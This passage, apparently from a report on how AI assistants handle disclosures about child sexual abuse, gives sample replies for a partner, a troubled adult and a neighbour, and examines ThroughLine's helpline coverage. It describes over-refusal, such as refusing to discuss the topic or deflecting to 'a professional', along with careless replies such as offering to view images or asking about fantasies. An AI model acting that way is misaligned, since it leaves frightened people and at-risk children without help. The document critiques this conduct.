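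If he learns what she knows, he might destroy evidence or become violent, which are two of the dangers in the study by Prakash and colleagues. The advice about the phone and about not telling him addresses both. Once the immediate steps are clear, the assistant can mention Stop It Now, which also helps relatives and friends, according to the Lucy Faithfull Foundation's *Signposting to our helpline*.

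An assistant that responds to the words "sexual images of children" by saying it can't discuss such content is over-refusing. A careless assistant might offer to look at the images or suggest that she first ask her husband for an explanation, and either reply could sound kind.

If she says he has found out and is threatening her, or threatening to kill himself, the assistant should tell her to get to safety and call the emergency services. If she asks how to delete the files to protect her family, it should decline and explain that deleting them could destroy evidence about a child who is still being abused. She may be asking out of fear, with no wish to excuse him, so the assistant can suggest a lawyer and a helpline in the same reply.

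### The troubled adult

If the troubled adult, who asked where to get help, is in the UK or the US, the assistant could answer:

> "Stop It Now has a confidential helpline for people worried about their own sexual thoughts about children. The number is 0808 1000 900 in the UK and 1-888-773-8368 in the US. If you'd rather not talk yet, you can start with ReDirection, a confidential online self-help programme. You're right that acting on this would hurt a child, and you can get help before anything happens. If you feel close to losing control, get away from the child, make sure another adult is with them, and call the emergency services if anyone is in danger."

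If a man asks for help with his attraction to children, replying only "Please speak to a professional" would be an over-refusal. An assistant could also carelessly reassure him too much, such as by telling him there is nothing to worry about or promising that therapy will remove the attraction. Asking for details of his fantasies would also be careless, because the assistant doesn't need them to find him a service.

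If he adds that he lives with his girlfriend and her son, the assistant can give the helpline and ask about the boy in one short reply: "Please contact Stop It Now today, and don't be alone with him until you've made a plan with them. Do you feel at risk of hurting him now?" If he says yes, the boy's safety tonight comes first. If he starts to excuse sexual contact with the boy, the assistant should say plainly that it would be abuse and treat the danger as urgent.

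He might instead ask for a sexual story about a child, saying it would help him control himself. The assistant should refuse and explain why, but keep talking about help and offer a next step. If the Stop It Now helpline is open, the assistant could say, "I won't write that, because it sexualizes a child. If the urge is strong right now, Stop It Now can help you work out how to get through tonight."

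### The child next door

The emergency question needs the shortest answer:

> "Call the emergency services now: 999 in the UK, 911 in the US or Canada, 112 in much of Europe. Give them the address and tell them what you can see or hear."

Giving several emergency numbers is faster than asking where the person is. An assistant that explains its limits, or says it can't discuss violence against children, wastes time when the boy may need help immediately. A careless assistant might start with a list of signs of abuse, or tell the neighbour to confront the attacker alone.

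After the call, the assistant can help the neighbour write down what happened and when. If the neighbour heard something last week and the boy is not in danger now, child protection services are usually the right place to report it. If the shouting starts again, the assistant should tell the neighbour to call the emergency number.

### When is a helpline number enough?

The neighbour needs little more than a helpline number. The right number also answers the troubled adult's question, though a sentence about what happens when he calls might make it easier for him to use. Giving the parent or the moderator only a number deflects the question, and so does repeating a number to someone who has said that they called it and got no help.

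A referral is useful only if the service exists in the user's country, is open and deals with the problem. The Out of the Shadows Index, which compares how countries respond to child sexual abuse, found an accessible child helpline in only half of the countries assessed, according to Child Helpline International's *Out of the shadows*. Even well-established services can have short opening hours. According to a notice on NSPCC's *New partnership as young people contact Childline about AI related sexual abuse* (2024), the British charity's helpline for worried adults takes calls from 10am to 4pm on weekdays. People can email at any time. If a parent asks for help at midnight, the assistant should give the email option and tell them to call the police if the danger can't wait.

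The third condition is the easiest to overlook, since many helplines sound suitable. WeProtect Global Alliance's *Global Threat Assessment 2025* (2025) lists separate services for children, for people who want to report CSAM, and for people worried about their own sexual thoughts. Applied to the people in this section, the choice might look like this:

| Who asks | A service that fits | A poor substitute |
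|---|---|---|
| Parent worried about a coach | The club's child protection officer; a helpline for adults worried about a child | A suicide line |
| Child who is being abused | A child helpline, or the emergency services if in danger | A helpline for worried adults |
| Partner | The police, then Stop It Now | A website for reporting images found online |
| Troubled adult | Stop It Now or ReDirection | A suicide line, unless he is suicidal |
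| Neighbour | The emergency services | Any helpline that could be closed or busy |

### What ThroughLine covers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have hired ThroughLine, a New Zealand startup, to direct users to crisis support. Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026) reports that ThroughLine keeps a constantly checked network of 1,600 helplines in 180 countries. When an AI company's system flags a user as at risk of self-harm, domestic violence or an eating disorder, ThroughLine finds a nearby service staffed by people. Its founder, Elliot Taylor, told Reuters that the company's work has been limited to specific categories.

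The company's own figures are slightly lower. ThroughLine's *For Trust & Safety Teams* advertises more than 1,500 services in over 170 countries, covering 24 topics. ThroughLine's developer documentation, which dates from 2024 or earlier, lists sexual abuse and supporting others among its topics. It does not seem to list a topic for people who fear they might abuse a child, so an app would probably have to look for services for them under sexual abuse, alongside those for victims.

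In a 2026 version of the American list in ThroughLine's public directory, Find Helpline's *Lignes d’assistance (États-Unis) sur les sujets : abus sexuel*, Stop It Now is 27th of 29 services for sexual abuse, after a line for graduate students and another for doctors. A man who fears he might offend would have to scroll past more than two dozen services, many of them for victims, to find the one meant for him. He might reasonably conclude that none of them wants to hear from him. The British list is better. Stop It Now comes first in one version of Find Helpline's *Free sexual assault and abuse helplines in the United Kingdom*, with a description that mentions people concerned about child sexual abuse and its prevention.

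ThroughLine's *Priority Helpline Filtering* describes a short list of each country's most important helplines, but the list is available only for suicidal thoughts. A company that wants to show only a few helplines for sexual abuse has to choose them itself from the full list.

The automatic helpline messages in ChatGPT and Claude may not appear for a help-seeker. OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT may show one when its systems detect possible mental or emotional distress, and that the services listed depend on the user's location. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* describes a similar banner for emotional distress, suicidal thoughts and self-harm, which is triggered by a detection system separate from Claude. Neither page mentions child abuse or fear of offending.

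So the troubled adult may see no banner if he writes calmly, or a suicide line if he writes that he hates himself. That line could save his life if he is suicidal, as many people in his position have been, but he still won't know where to get help with the attraction. OpenAI says that crisis lines may not be the best choice for people who want long-term treatment. Whether or not a banner appears, the model has to name a suitable service in its own reply, and check the details if it can search the web.

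ThroughLine could fairly easily improve this by adding a topic for people worried about their own sexual thoughts or behaviour and putting specialist services first. It is already moving beyond its usual categories. Reuters reports that it is developing a tool for people who show signs of violent extremism, which would probably combine a specially trained chatbot with referrals to human services. Taylor argues that when an AI system ends a conversation after someone discloses a crisis, the person may be left without support and nobody will know. He has a commercial interest in this argument, but it applies equally to a man who has just told an assistant that he is afraid of hurting a child.
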